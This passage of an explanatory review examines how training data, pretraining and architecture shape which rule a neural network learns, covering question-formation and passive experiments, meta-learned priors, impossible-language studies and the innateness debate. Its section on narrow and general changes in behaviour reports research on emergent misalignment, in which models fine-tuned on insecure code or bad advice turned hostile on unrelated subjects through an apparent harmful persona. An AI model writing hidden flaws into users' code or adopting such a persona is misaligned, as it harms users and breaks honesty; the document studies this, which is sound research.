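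Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of statement in different proportions and tracked each run's score on disambiguating questions throughout training. They measured instability as the average change in score between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that swings between 20 and 80 per cent at every checkpoint has an instability of 0.6, and one that has settled is close to 0. Whatever the mixture, every stable run ended at either 100 per cent or 0. Runs that ended in between were still swinging, so an intermediate score partly reflected when training stopped.

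Variety affected stability separately. The researchers kept the copying task fully centre-embedded and changed the number of different sentence structures in it:

- With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen.
- With five to twenty, the scores swung back and forth.
- With fifty or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

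The same three stages appeared when 99 per cent of the statements were right-branching and the variety came from the remaining 1 per cent, but networks trained on enough variety settled on the linear rule. Variety therefore made a network more likely to follow some general rule, and the proportion of centre-embedded statements influenced which rule it followed.

Given these results, it makes little sense to ask which rule transformers prefer without specifying the network, training procedure and data. Petty and Frank measured a real and very consistent preference, but in shallow networks trained with early stopping and a loss on the output alone. Language models with the same six layers and the same 300,000 training steps can learn either rule, depending on which statements they copy. The inductive bias in these experiments is a property of the whole training procedure, and its effect depends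 on parts of the data that seem unrelated to the behaviour being tested.

### Two peaks across seeds

Zhao and colleagues found separate groups of successful and failed runs in their addition experiments, and they looked for the same pattern in question formation. In work revised in February 2026, they trained models with 80 random seeds per configuration for 600,000 steps, varying the mixture of statements and the number of layers.

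When centre-embedded statements reached 10 per cent of the copying data, the average score jumped from near 0 to about 80 per cent. Some runs stayed at 0, and the others scored between 80 and 100 per cent. More centre-embedded statements made the hierarchical rule more likely, but even when the copying data contained only these statements, some runs followed the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their statements were not varied enough, which would agree with Qin's results.

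Two peaks could be an artefact of scoring each first word as right or wrong. A network that gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 49 per cent on every question scores 0, and one that gives it 51 per cent can score 100. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) avoids this on the same task by reporting the average probability the model gives the main clause's auxiliary. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss on the disambiguating questions, and still found the two groups.

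The comparison between depths shows how misleading an average can be. With 90 per cent centre-embedded statements, three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent, and few followed either rule consistently. Six-layer networks mostly scored 100 per cent, with some at 0. If 56 of 80 six-layer runs followed the hierarchical rule on every question and the other 24 followed the linear rule, their average would also be 70 per cent, although no run would have scored near it. Someone who saw only the two averages would think the extra layers had made no difference. A count of the runs by rule, or the entropy calculated from it, would reveal the split.

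The extra layers made each network more likely to apply one rule consistently, but the seed still affected which rule it applied. All of these networks are tiny, with about 18 million weights at six layers, and Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks at once.

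## How pretraining changes which solution fine-tuning reaches

The networks in the question experiments started from random weights, but developers who want a particular behaviour from a language model usually fine-tune a pretrained one. A pretrained network and an untrained one with the same architecture can learn different rules from the same examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that pretraining can give a network an entirely different set of inductive biases.

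### The starting point as a prior

A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has to sort sentences into two classes, and two features could do the job. One feature, g, depends on grammar, and the other, s, depends on surface form. Each is either +1 or −1, and the model's output is

a × g + b × s,

where a and b are the weights. In every training example, g and s have the same value, which is also the right output. Any weights with a + b = 1 therefore fit the data perfectly.

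The two features never differ during training, so gradient descent always changes their weights, a and b, by equal amounts, and the difference a − b stays where it started. The data determine the sum of the weights, and the starting point determines how the model divides that sum between the two features.

| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) | Output when g = +1 and s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
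| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.6 |

In this model, training reaches the pair of weights nearest to the starting point among all pairs that fit the data. This pair is also the most probable one under Bayes' rule if the prior is bell-shaped and centred on the starting weights, so choosing a starting point amounts to choosing a prior.

Pretraining can also matter when a and b start at zero, as they might in a new output layer. Suppose the pretrained network represents the grammatical feature three times as strongly as the surface feature, so that the output is a × 3g + b × s. Each training step changes a three times as much as b, and each unit of change in a has three times the effect on the output. After training, the grammatical feature therefore contributes 0.9 to the output and the surface feature 0.1. If the strengths were reversed, the network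 would still represent the grammatical feature but would hardly use it.

Fine-tuned models stay very close to their pretrained weights, according to research reviewed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). However, training a deep network is not guaranteed to reach the solution nearest to its starting weights.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

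Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining a network needs before it prefers grammatical features. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was trained on about 30 billion words.

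They fine-tuned every model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. The score was 1 if a model always followed the grammatical feature and −1 if it always followed the surface feature.

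A model cannot prefer a feature that it does not represent, so the researchers also ran control tasks in which a single feature determined the label. Most models passed, even after little pretraining, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features. On the ambiguous tasks, the twelve new models mostly followed surface features. Only RoBERTa-base followed grammatical features with any regularity, and it still often followed surface ones.

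The researchers then replaced up to 1 per cent of the training examples with sentences that only the grammatical feature classified correctly.

| Words of pretraining text | Disambiguating examples needed before the grammatical feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
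| about 30 billion | the change had already begun at 0% |

Training examples that fit only the grammatical rule could override the models' preference for surface features, and more pretraining weakened that preference. In one task, the surface feature was whether every word began with a capital letter, as in a title, and the grammatical feature was whether the sentence contained an irregular past-tense verb. RoBERTa-base needed 10 of these disambiguating examples in 10,000 to learn the grammatical rule, while models pretrained on less text (100 million and 1 billion words) needed 100.

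RoBERTa-base was pretrained on more text than the other models, and that text came from a wider range of sources. There was only one pretrained copy of the model, so its pretraining seed may have mattered too. The preference for grammar also varied greatly between tasks. Most models used grammar rather than sentence length, even without disambiguating examples, but strongly favoured capital letters over grammar. Describing any of these models as having a single degree of grammatical bias would therefore be misleading.

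### Pretrained models on the question task

Among the networks that McCoy and colleagues (2020) trained from scratch, none without a tree structure followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave much the same question task to T5 and BART, transformers pretrained to restore missing or scrambled text, and to their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. They fine-tuned each model to produce an output from an input, the same objective on which transformers trained from scratch had learned the linear rule.

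They added German questions and a second task, which was to turn active sentences into passive ones. The training sentences for this task fit both a hierarchical rule, which moves the object to the front, and a linear rule, which moves the second noun phrase. The linear rule turns "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" into "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". The table gives the percentage of disambiguating sentences in which each model moved the correct auxiliary or noun.

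| Model | Pretrained | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 11 | 33 | 5 | 44 |
| Small transformer | no | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| T5 | yes | 87 | – | 100 | – |
| mT5 | yes | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BART | yes | 96 | – | 100 | – |
| mBART | yes | 59 | 82 | 80 | 98 |

The pretrained models were also much larger than the untrained ones, so the researchers retrained the large models from random weights for up to 500 passes through the data. Even at their best point in training, these models moved the right auxiliary in only 38 to 50 per cent of questions and followed neither rule consistently. The large architecture alone was not enough to produce the hierarchical rule on this amount of data.

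The pretrained models may not have solved an ambiguous problem, since their pretraining text might have shown them the answer. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences from mT5's pretraining text for statements next to the matching question. They found 13 such pairs, all consistent with the linear rule, and estimated that the whole English part of the text contained about two pairs inconsistent with that rule.

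This search uses a strict standard of evidence. A question such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" counts against the linear rule even without a matching statement beside it. Such decisive questions made up about 0.07 per cent of the questions in Nina's recordings. Mueller and colleagues estimate that mT5's training data included 3.8 billion English sentences. If one in a hundred was a question and the same rate applied, the data contained about 25,000 decisive questions. The model's training data as a whole were therefore probably not ambiguous, even though the fine-tuning data were.

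In a further test, mT5 learned to form questions in English but only to copy sentences in German. When asked for German questions, it almost always moved the right auxiliary, though it also left a copy in the original place. After similar training on English passives, it moved the right German noun but kept English word order and the wrong case endings. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model only a short sequence of steps, which it applied to sentence structure it could already identify in both languages.

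### Installing a bias on purpose

If the starting weights act as a prior, researchers can try to choose that prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025, wanted a network to favour languages with short definitions. Their languages are artificial sets of strings, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wrote a program that builds definitions from a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", and gives definitions with fewer operations a higher probability. They then transferred this prior to an LSTM by meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly:

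1. The program draws a language at random.
2. A copy of the network trains on some strings from it.
3. The researchers measure the copy's errors on other strings from the same language.
4. They adjust the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

The cycle repeats for 25,000 languages. If θ stands for the starting weights and U_L(θ) for the weights after training on language L, the procedure minimises

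average over L of loss_L(U_L(θ)).

Ordinary pretraining minimises the average of loss_L(θ), which favours weights that already do well, whereas meta-learning favours weights that do well after a little more training. McCoy and Griffiths tried ordinary pretraining for the same purpose as meta-learning, but it did not work well.

When tested on 56 new languages, the network learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian model that searches through definitions directly. The same LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

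The benefit was much smaller for English. After training on 8.5 million words of speech to children, the network had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary LSTM (lower perplexity means better word prediction). The largest difference appeared in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the data, where perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2. The network also handled repeated structures better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", as one would expect after practice with "one or more copies of". On one grammar test, its advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the items with repeated structures.

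Whether the network acquired a prior is disputed. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Orr Well, Idan Tarshish and colleagues pointed out that a Bayesian prior keeps its influence for as long as learning continues, whereas a starting point is only where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each small set of examples for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network made more errors on new strings, most clearly when few of those strings had appeared in training.

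They also tested how well the network had learned the language of a's followed by an equal number of b's. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. It ended strings correctly for up to 38 a's and ended every longer string too early. With 100,000 examples, it was correct only up to 45 a's, although an LSTM can represent the exact rule and the Bayesian model had learned it.

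In the two-weight model, the influence of the starting point never fades, because training cannot change a − b. Well and colleagues' results show that it can fade in a deep network. The installed bias greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but only when training was brief.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000. A network can hardly learn a probability distribution over languages from just one, so they think it instead acquires reusable mechanisms, such as counters, that later training can build on.

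A simpler method is to train a language model briefly on an artificial language before its ordinary pretraining. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) calls this pre-pretraining. It compares several artificial languages in transformers with 160 million parameters, which were then trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. The most useful language consisted of brackets that must all close but may cross, as in ([{])}. Training on about 30 million tokens of it lowered the later loss on English more than training on the same amount of extra English did. Random strings raised the loss, so the benefit did not come from extra training alone. Too much training on brackets was also harmful.

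All four artificial languages improved the models' scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, but extra English did not. A one-billion-parameter model with pre-pretraining reached the same loss as one trained normally on 1.6 billion tokens, while using a third fewer tokens in total. Attention heads that formed during the bracket training remained important for the model's grammar, which fits Goodale's account. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so they have far more opportunity to learn the same mechanisms from text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the study of three-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier, disputes the linguistic explanation, as its title indicates.

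### Architecture and data at different stages

These experiments show that a network's biases can come from earlier training data as well as from its architecture. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the pretrained and randomly initialized versions of mT5 had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, so the difference came from the earlier data. But the architecture affects which biases earlier data can produce. McCoy and Griffiths found that their prior transferred less well to transformers than to LSTMs, and the language that worked best for Hu and colleagues was one whose rule transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. Earlier data also do not always produce the expected bias, as probes of models pretrained on Othello showed.

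Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) blur the distinction further in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* by learning part of the architecture from data. Each unit in a network passes its input through a fixed curve called an activation function. They replaced the usual curves with two adjustable ones, each defined by 64 numbers, and tuned them on one dataset. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from random weights, on either the same dataset or another, so only those 128 numbers carried over.

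In more than 6,000 training runs, curves tuned on a dataset improved results on that dataset in all seven cases. Curves tuned on ordinary text usually helped with other text and with computer code, but curves tuned on mathematics made networks worse at language than standard networks. Even different types of mathematics question benefited from different curves. Tuning raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points in a network trained on all the types and by 3.5 to 7.5 points in networks trained on a single type. Curves tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the useful curves must reflect more than word frequencies.

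This is evidence against the idea that one general preference for simplicity suits all of a language model's training data equally well. However, the networks had at most 120 million parameters, and the study measured how well they learned, not which solution they reached when two fit the data.

### Narrow and general changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning a current chat model raises the same problem, but with behaviour instead of grammar. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. At least two changes in behaviour fit these examples. The model could write insecure code and otherwise stay the same, or it could act against users' interests on every subject. Questions unrelated to programming can distinguish between these two changes. On a selected set of such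 questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

A control experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a security class. Fine-tuning on these examples did not make the model hostile in other contexts. The broad change in behavior therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, not just on the code.

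The effect extends beyond harmful behaviour. In later work by the same group, a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. But fine-tuning can also generalise surprisingly little. A model that learns a fact stated in one direction may fail to give it in reverse, even though it can often make the same inference when the fact is in its prompt. Any explanation of emergent misalignment has to allow for cases where fine-tuning reaches the narrow solution.

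Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller open models by fine-tuning them on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then investigated why the models did not learn to give bad advice only on the subject in their training data. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects, they obtained a model that gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. The network could therefore represent the narrow solution, so its bias toward the general one was a soft constraint.

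For a weight change of a given size, the general solution fitted the bad advice better than the narrow one. It was also more stable, since random changes to the weights damaged its fit less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution. This resembles the two-weight model, in which training reaches the solution that fits the data with the smallest change from the starting point. It is also loosely consistent with the volume hypothesis, because a solution that still fits the data after random weight changes occupies more of the surrounding weight space.

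The uniformity of the training examples may contribute too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* examines 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of which show emergent misalignment. The researchers ran web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences in its internal activity over the first few tokens. These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

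So some of what these models learned was a constant shift, applied to every input. If every fine-tuning example concerns finance, a permanent shift towards finance fits the examples as well as one that applies only when the user asks about money, and the model doesn't have to learn when to apply the permanent one. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

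The traces reveal the subject of the training data, so they cannot by themselves explain why bad financial advice leads to hostile answers about other subjects. But they are a reason to be cautious about applying these results to the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, where the examples cover many subjects.

### Simple concepts or patterns in the text

A simplicity bias that works on concepts from pretraining can explain the preference for the general solution. A pretrained model already distinguishes helpful from harmful advisers, so becoming a harmful one takes a single change. Being harmful only about medicine takes the same change plus a condition on when to apply it. The general solution therefore has the shorter description relative to what the model already contains, even if that description would be much longer for a network with random weights. The comparisons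 of weight change and stability support this explanation.

Alternatively, the model may have learned from its training text that authors and characters who knowingly give dangerous medical advice are often malicious in other ways. Suppose that generally malicious characters are twenty times as common in the text as characters who are malicious only about medicine, and that both are equally likely to write the fine-tuning examples. By Bayes' rule, the general interpretation remains twenty times as probable however many such examples the model receives, even if the model has no preference for short descriptions.

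Betley's control experiment supports this account, because supplying insecure code to a security class gives no sign of malice. Work by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also supports it. They looked inside GPT-4o for features that became more active as misalignment emerged. The most influential feature was also active in pretraining text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model's answers more harmful, and suppressing it made them less so. The fine-tuning seems to have selected a persona, a pattern of character and behaviour that the model had learned from text.

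These findings don't rule out a simplicity bias, since the pretraining text also affects which concepts are simple for the model. A pattern that is common in that text is likely to have a strong internal representation, so a small weight change can produce it. Because Turner, Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency and stability in pretrained networks, their results could reflect either a general preference for simple solutions or how often such characters appear in the text.

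Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by pretraining a model on stories in which people who give bad medical advice are reliably kind and honest about everything else. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made the model harmful on every subject, that would be good evidence for a preference that does not come from the pretraining text. If the model stayed harmless on other subjects, the text would be the better explanation, and a developer could not predict the result of fine-tuning from the architecture and the fine-tuning examples alone.

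## How far the comparison with children's language learning applies to artificial networks

Children who hear different sentences learn the same rule for forming questions, and almost every copy of BERT gave the same wrong answers about passive sentences. In both cases the learners agreed where their data did not settle the answer, so they must have shared some constraint. This inference works for any kind of learner, but predicting what a network will learn next also requires knowing what the constraint is.

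### What agreement between learners shows

Suppose fifty networks learn to sort pictures of parcels. In training, every parcel they should accept is red and round, and every parcel they should reject is blue and square. After training, all fifty accept a red square parcel. If each network had been equally likely to accept or reject it, the chance of a unanimous result would have been 2 × (1/2)^50, or about one in 560 trillion. The networks therefore share some constraint that favours accepting the red square parcel.

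The networks may favour colour over shape, or they may favour whichever feature changes the most pixels, which in these pictures is colour. Both explanations fit the result, and training more networks on the original pictures wouldn't help the researcher choose between them. The researcher could instead train networks on a new set of brown parcels, where the ones to accept are round with a tiny red label and the ones to reject are square with a tiny blue label. Networks that favour colour will then accept a square parcel with a red label, while networks that favour the feature that changes the most pixels will reject it, because that feature is now shape.

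The inference also depends on the data being ambiguous. If the training pictures included a few red square parcels that the researcher overlooked, the networks could have learned the answer from those. Pullum and Scholz raised the same possibility about children. Learners can also agree for reasons other than their shared design. All the copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights, so their agreement may come from the text used to produce those weights rather than from the architecture.

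Besides observing that children agree, linguists proposed a specific constraint, that rules of grammar depend on phrase structure. This constraint predicted which mistakes children would not make in Crain and Nakayama's experiment. A similar prediction about a network would need an equally specific account of its biases.

### A few options or many soft constraints

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue that language models can help linguists understand learning without replacing linguistic theory. In their 2026 reply to commentators, they object to the assumption that children's innate biases must be narrowly linguistic and must rule grammars out completely. They do not take the many soft constraints in large networks as evidence that children lack innate biases, because soft constraints could also be innate and even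 specific to language.

In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) reject describing children's language learning in terms of inductive biases. They argue that this description assumes children learn by gradual induction, which a list of built-in preferences merely speeds up. In their view, universal grammar instead allows only limited structural options, and children quickly pick out the options of their own language from a few "signature sentences".

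The two accounts differ greatly in how much they let a researcher predict. Suppose a grammar consists of ten yes-or-no options. Ten well-chosen sentences could identify the right grammar out of 1,024, and with it everything the grammar implies about sentences the child has never heard. Now suppose a learner has ten independent soft preferences, each prevailing nine times in ten. All ten prevail in only about 35 per cent of learners. Knowing that a learner followed one preference doesn't help to predict whether it will follow the others, so a researcher has to measure each one. In real networks the preferences may also interact, as attention and the type of recurrent unit did in the question experiments.

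A 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues complicates the idea of a hard constraint in people. Participants learned rules of a real language and also invented rules that depended on counting words, which no known human language uses. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learned the invented version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bever and colleagues accept that people can master both kinds of rule, but emphasise that the real language activated Broca's area, a brain region associated with language, while the invented rules activated only areas used for general problem-solving.

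If Bever and colleagues are right, the hard constraint applies to one part of the mind, and a person can get around it by using another part. Behaviour alone would not reveal the constraint. The same caution applies to networks, since two networks could give the same answers through different internal computations.

### Whether language models bear on innateness at all

Chomsky, Andrea Moro, Johan Bolhuis and Roni Katzir are among those who deny that we can learn anything from language models about what is innate in people. One of their arguments is that a network could learn to approximate any pattern, so its success with language is uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to an objection to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles he used to describe the planets' motions. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so matching the planets' paths did not explain why the planets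 move as they do.

Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, replies that learners with the same theoretical capacity can differ greatly in practice. A three-layer network can approximate any computable function but predicts text badly, and LSTMs did worse than transformers. Researchers can therefore compare such learners to find out which biases help with language. The experiments with Boolean functions support this reply, because networks that could represent every function learned only a tiny fraction of them.

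In 2024, Danny Fox and Katzir made a different objection, arguing that language models make neither of two distinctions that linguists make. The first is between a speaker's competence, or underlying knowledge, and performance, which includes slips and lapses of memory. The second is between whether a sentence is correct and whether it is likely. For example, GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49, which is 64 times the probability it gives "The ancient crustaceans expired".

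Futrell and Mahowald reply that the second sentence contains rarer words, so this comparison provides little evidence about grammar. A better test compares sentences that differ only in the grammatical point being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability every time with plural subjects and 79 per cent of the time with singular ones. People produce the right verb in about 85 per cent of such sentences. Futrell and Mahowald add that linguists also have to infer competence from performance, including people's judgements about sentences. Their reply shows that an imperfect record doesn't rule out grammatical knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether a network's knowledge resembles a speaker's.

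Unlike Chomsky, Piantadosi regards the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument as essentially settled against nativism, because language models learned grammar even though engineers built in none of the innate principles that linguists in Chomsky's tradition had said children need. He also cites a proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that a learner can find the right grammar among all possible computations from correct examples alone.

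For example, he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it moved the right "is". However, a large language model has probably seen thousands of questions that rule out the linear rule, as the estimate for mT5's pretraining text suggests. ChatGPT's answer therefore shows that a network can learn the hierarchical rule from plentiful evidence, which few people now doubt, but not which rule the network would have learned without such evidence.

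Of the conclusions that Ramsey and Stich distinguished, Piantadosi's argument mainly challenges rationalism, because it offers an explanation of children's success that doesn't require innate information about language. The argument is compatible with minimal nativism, because even a network with no built-in linguistic principles has strong biases. The challenge to rationalism is weaker if the network needs far more evidence than a child does, and Piantadosi accepts that current training sets are at least a few thousand times too large.

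Portelance and Jasbi (2025), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, think that language models can fit within Chomsky's programme. They compare an untrained network to a theory of what any language learner assumes, and a trained one to the grammar of a particular language. But they conclude that large language models fall well short of Chomsky's standard of explanatory adequacy, which requires a model to learn from the amount and kind of data that children receive.

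### Learning from a child's amount of text

In the professional households mentioned earlier, children heard about two million utterances a year. At four words per utterance, that is 8 million words a year. At that rate, a child would need about 125,000 years to hear a trillion words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) reports that current models are trained on trillions of words.

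The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on limited text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, one allowing under 10 million words and the other under 100 million. A child in a talkative household would hear 10 million words in about fifteen months and 100 million in twelve or thirteen years. The 2026 competition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

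The limits on words make the comparison fairer, but it is still uneven. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a network may go through its text ten times, which allows it to process up to a billion words in the larger track, and there is no limit on computing power. In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the smaller track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words and can use the words on both sides of each gap. The choice of which words to hide also changed during training. Children hear sentences in order and have to interpret them before they know how they end, so the winning method resembles children's learning less than some other methods do.

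The text differs too. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first competition was of a kind that children might plausibly encounter. *BabyBabelLM* also cites a 2025 study of English, French and German in which training networks on the speech that adults address to children did not consistently improve their learning of grammar, even though such speech tends to be simple and repetitive.

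Networks can still learn a good deal of grammar from this much text. Piantadosi cites a 2020 study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words reliably encoded most of the syntactic and semantic features tested. He predicts that small changes to the architecture would be enough for models to learn from the amount of language a child receives.

However, a model that encodes a grammatical feature may still not use it to generalize from ambiguous data. Most of the RoBERTa models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained could identify grammatical features but preferred surface ones, even after a billion words. Children seem to choose hierarchical rules with a hundredth as much input. This difference is the clearest sign that those networks lacked some bias that children have, although children also see what people are talking about and the networks had only text.

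If a future system made childlike choices from about as much data as a child receives, it would show that its bias is sufficient to produce them, and it would be hard to maintain that only innate linguistic principles could. But *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) warns that with so little text, the result depends mostly on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights. Anyone treating the network as a model of a child would need independent reasons to think that children have similar biases. Winning a competition isn't such a reason, because competitors choose designs for their scores on tests of English.

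### Impossible languages

Networks might also share children's biases without needing the same amount of data. One way to test this is to check whether networks learn human languages more easily than what linguists call impossible languages, which people could not acquire naturally. In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Moro and Bolhuis made similar claims.

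Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering the English text from the BabyLM competition. They trained GPT-2 from random weights on each altered version, with five seeds, and measured its perplexity on new sentences from the same version. The table applies their alterations to an invented sentence, "She feeds the cat every morning". R is a marker they inserted at a random position, and S marks a singular verb.

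| Alteration | Example | Perplexity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| a new random order for every sentence | cat morning She every feeds the | highest of all |
| one fixed random order for each sentence length | every She morning the feeds cat | next highest |
| a fixed reordering within each group of three | the She feeds morning cat every | slightly higher |
| words in odd positions first, then the rest | She the every feeds cat morning | slightly higher |
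| everything after the marker reversed | She feeds R morning every cat the | slightly higher |
| the verb's ending moved four words along | She feed the cat every morning S | very slightly higher |

In every case, GPT-2 learned the control more efficiently than the altered version. The control was ordinary English for the first four alterations and English with the same markers for the others, so the markers could not explain the difference.

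The first row is weak evidence about GPT-2's biases, because random shuffling destroys information that no learner could recover. Six different words have 720 possible orders, so specifying a random one takes about 9.5 bits. Most of these orders are not English, so specifying the order of the words in an English sentence takes far fewer bits. Even a perfect learner would therefore have a higher perplexity on the shuffled text. Reversal is different because each English sentence corresponds to exactly one reversed sentence. A perfect learner that knew the rule would predict whole sentences equally well in both versions, so any gap must come from the learner.

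The rule in the last row is closest to those that interest linguists, since it requires counting words. Kallini and colleagues examined it more closely by measuring surprisal, which is −log₂ p for an item to which the network gave probability p. The marker's surprisal was lowest when it came directly after the verb. The networks also learned to predict it four places later, but less well, and they did better at counting tokens than whole words.

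The researchers then looked at how the networks chose between singular and plural markers. They ran a network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of the network's internal activity with activity from the plural version, and checked whether it now predicted a plural marker. In all the networks, information about the subject moved to the position just before the marker at about the third layer. The networks therefore developed much the same mechanism for the counting rule as for the natural one, but more slowly. If Bever and colleagues are right about the brain-imaging results, people differ from GPT-2 here, because people handle the two kinds of rule in different brain areas.

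Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 favours information locality, the tendency for words that help predict one another to be close together. Human languages have this property, perhaps because people also process sentences as they arrive. A preference for locality would explain why a marker is harder to learn when it is moved away from its verb. It would not make English easier to learn than fully reversed English, because reversal keeps every pair of words the same distance apart. The difference in difficulty between those two was indeed small.

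The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment doesn't compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. Placing a marker directly after the verb is as linear a rule as placing it four words later. A better comparison would test a marker placed after the fourth word against one placed after a whole phrase, whatever its length. The marker results show that GPT-2 favours short distances, but without such a comparison they reveal little about whether it favours the hierarchical rules in Chomsky's argument.

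In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell argue that language models often learn impossible and real languages equally well, and that the impossible languages that are harder to learn are more complex or more random. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language in the 2024 study was harder than its control. They attribute this to biases that suit language but need not be specific to it. Futrell and Mahowald are right about the results, but Bowers and Mitchell's explanation fits several of them. For example, a language with a separate arbitrary word order for each sentence length requires a long description, so a general simplicity bias would make it hard to learn.

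The preference for real languages also proved fragile. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each, using about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They compared the networks' average perplexity over all of training.

| Alteration | Cases in which the network did better on the real language |
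|---|---|
| neighbouring words swapped | 8 of 9 |
| first and third words swapped | 2 of 9 |
| whole sentence reversed | 2 of 9 |
| the other three alterations combined | 16 of 27 |
| all alterations | 28 of 54 |

The total is almost exactly what chance would give, and in most cases the two learning curves nearly coincided. Ziv and colleagues also found that the real languages differed more from one another than from their own altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than every altered version of the other languages. They conclude that GPT-2 doesn't separate possible languages from impossible ones.

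Opposite preferences could also cancel out and produce an even total. The networks nearly always did worse when neighbouring words were swapped, but usually did better when only the first and third words were swapped. Each alteration was tested on only nine languages, so either pattern could be due to chance. The researchers apparently trained only one network on each of the 81 sets of training text, since they report about 81 hours of computing time at about an hour per run. Kallini and colleagues could check that their results held across five random seeds.

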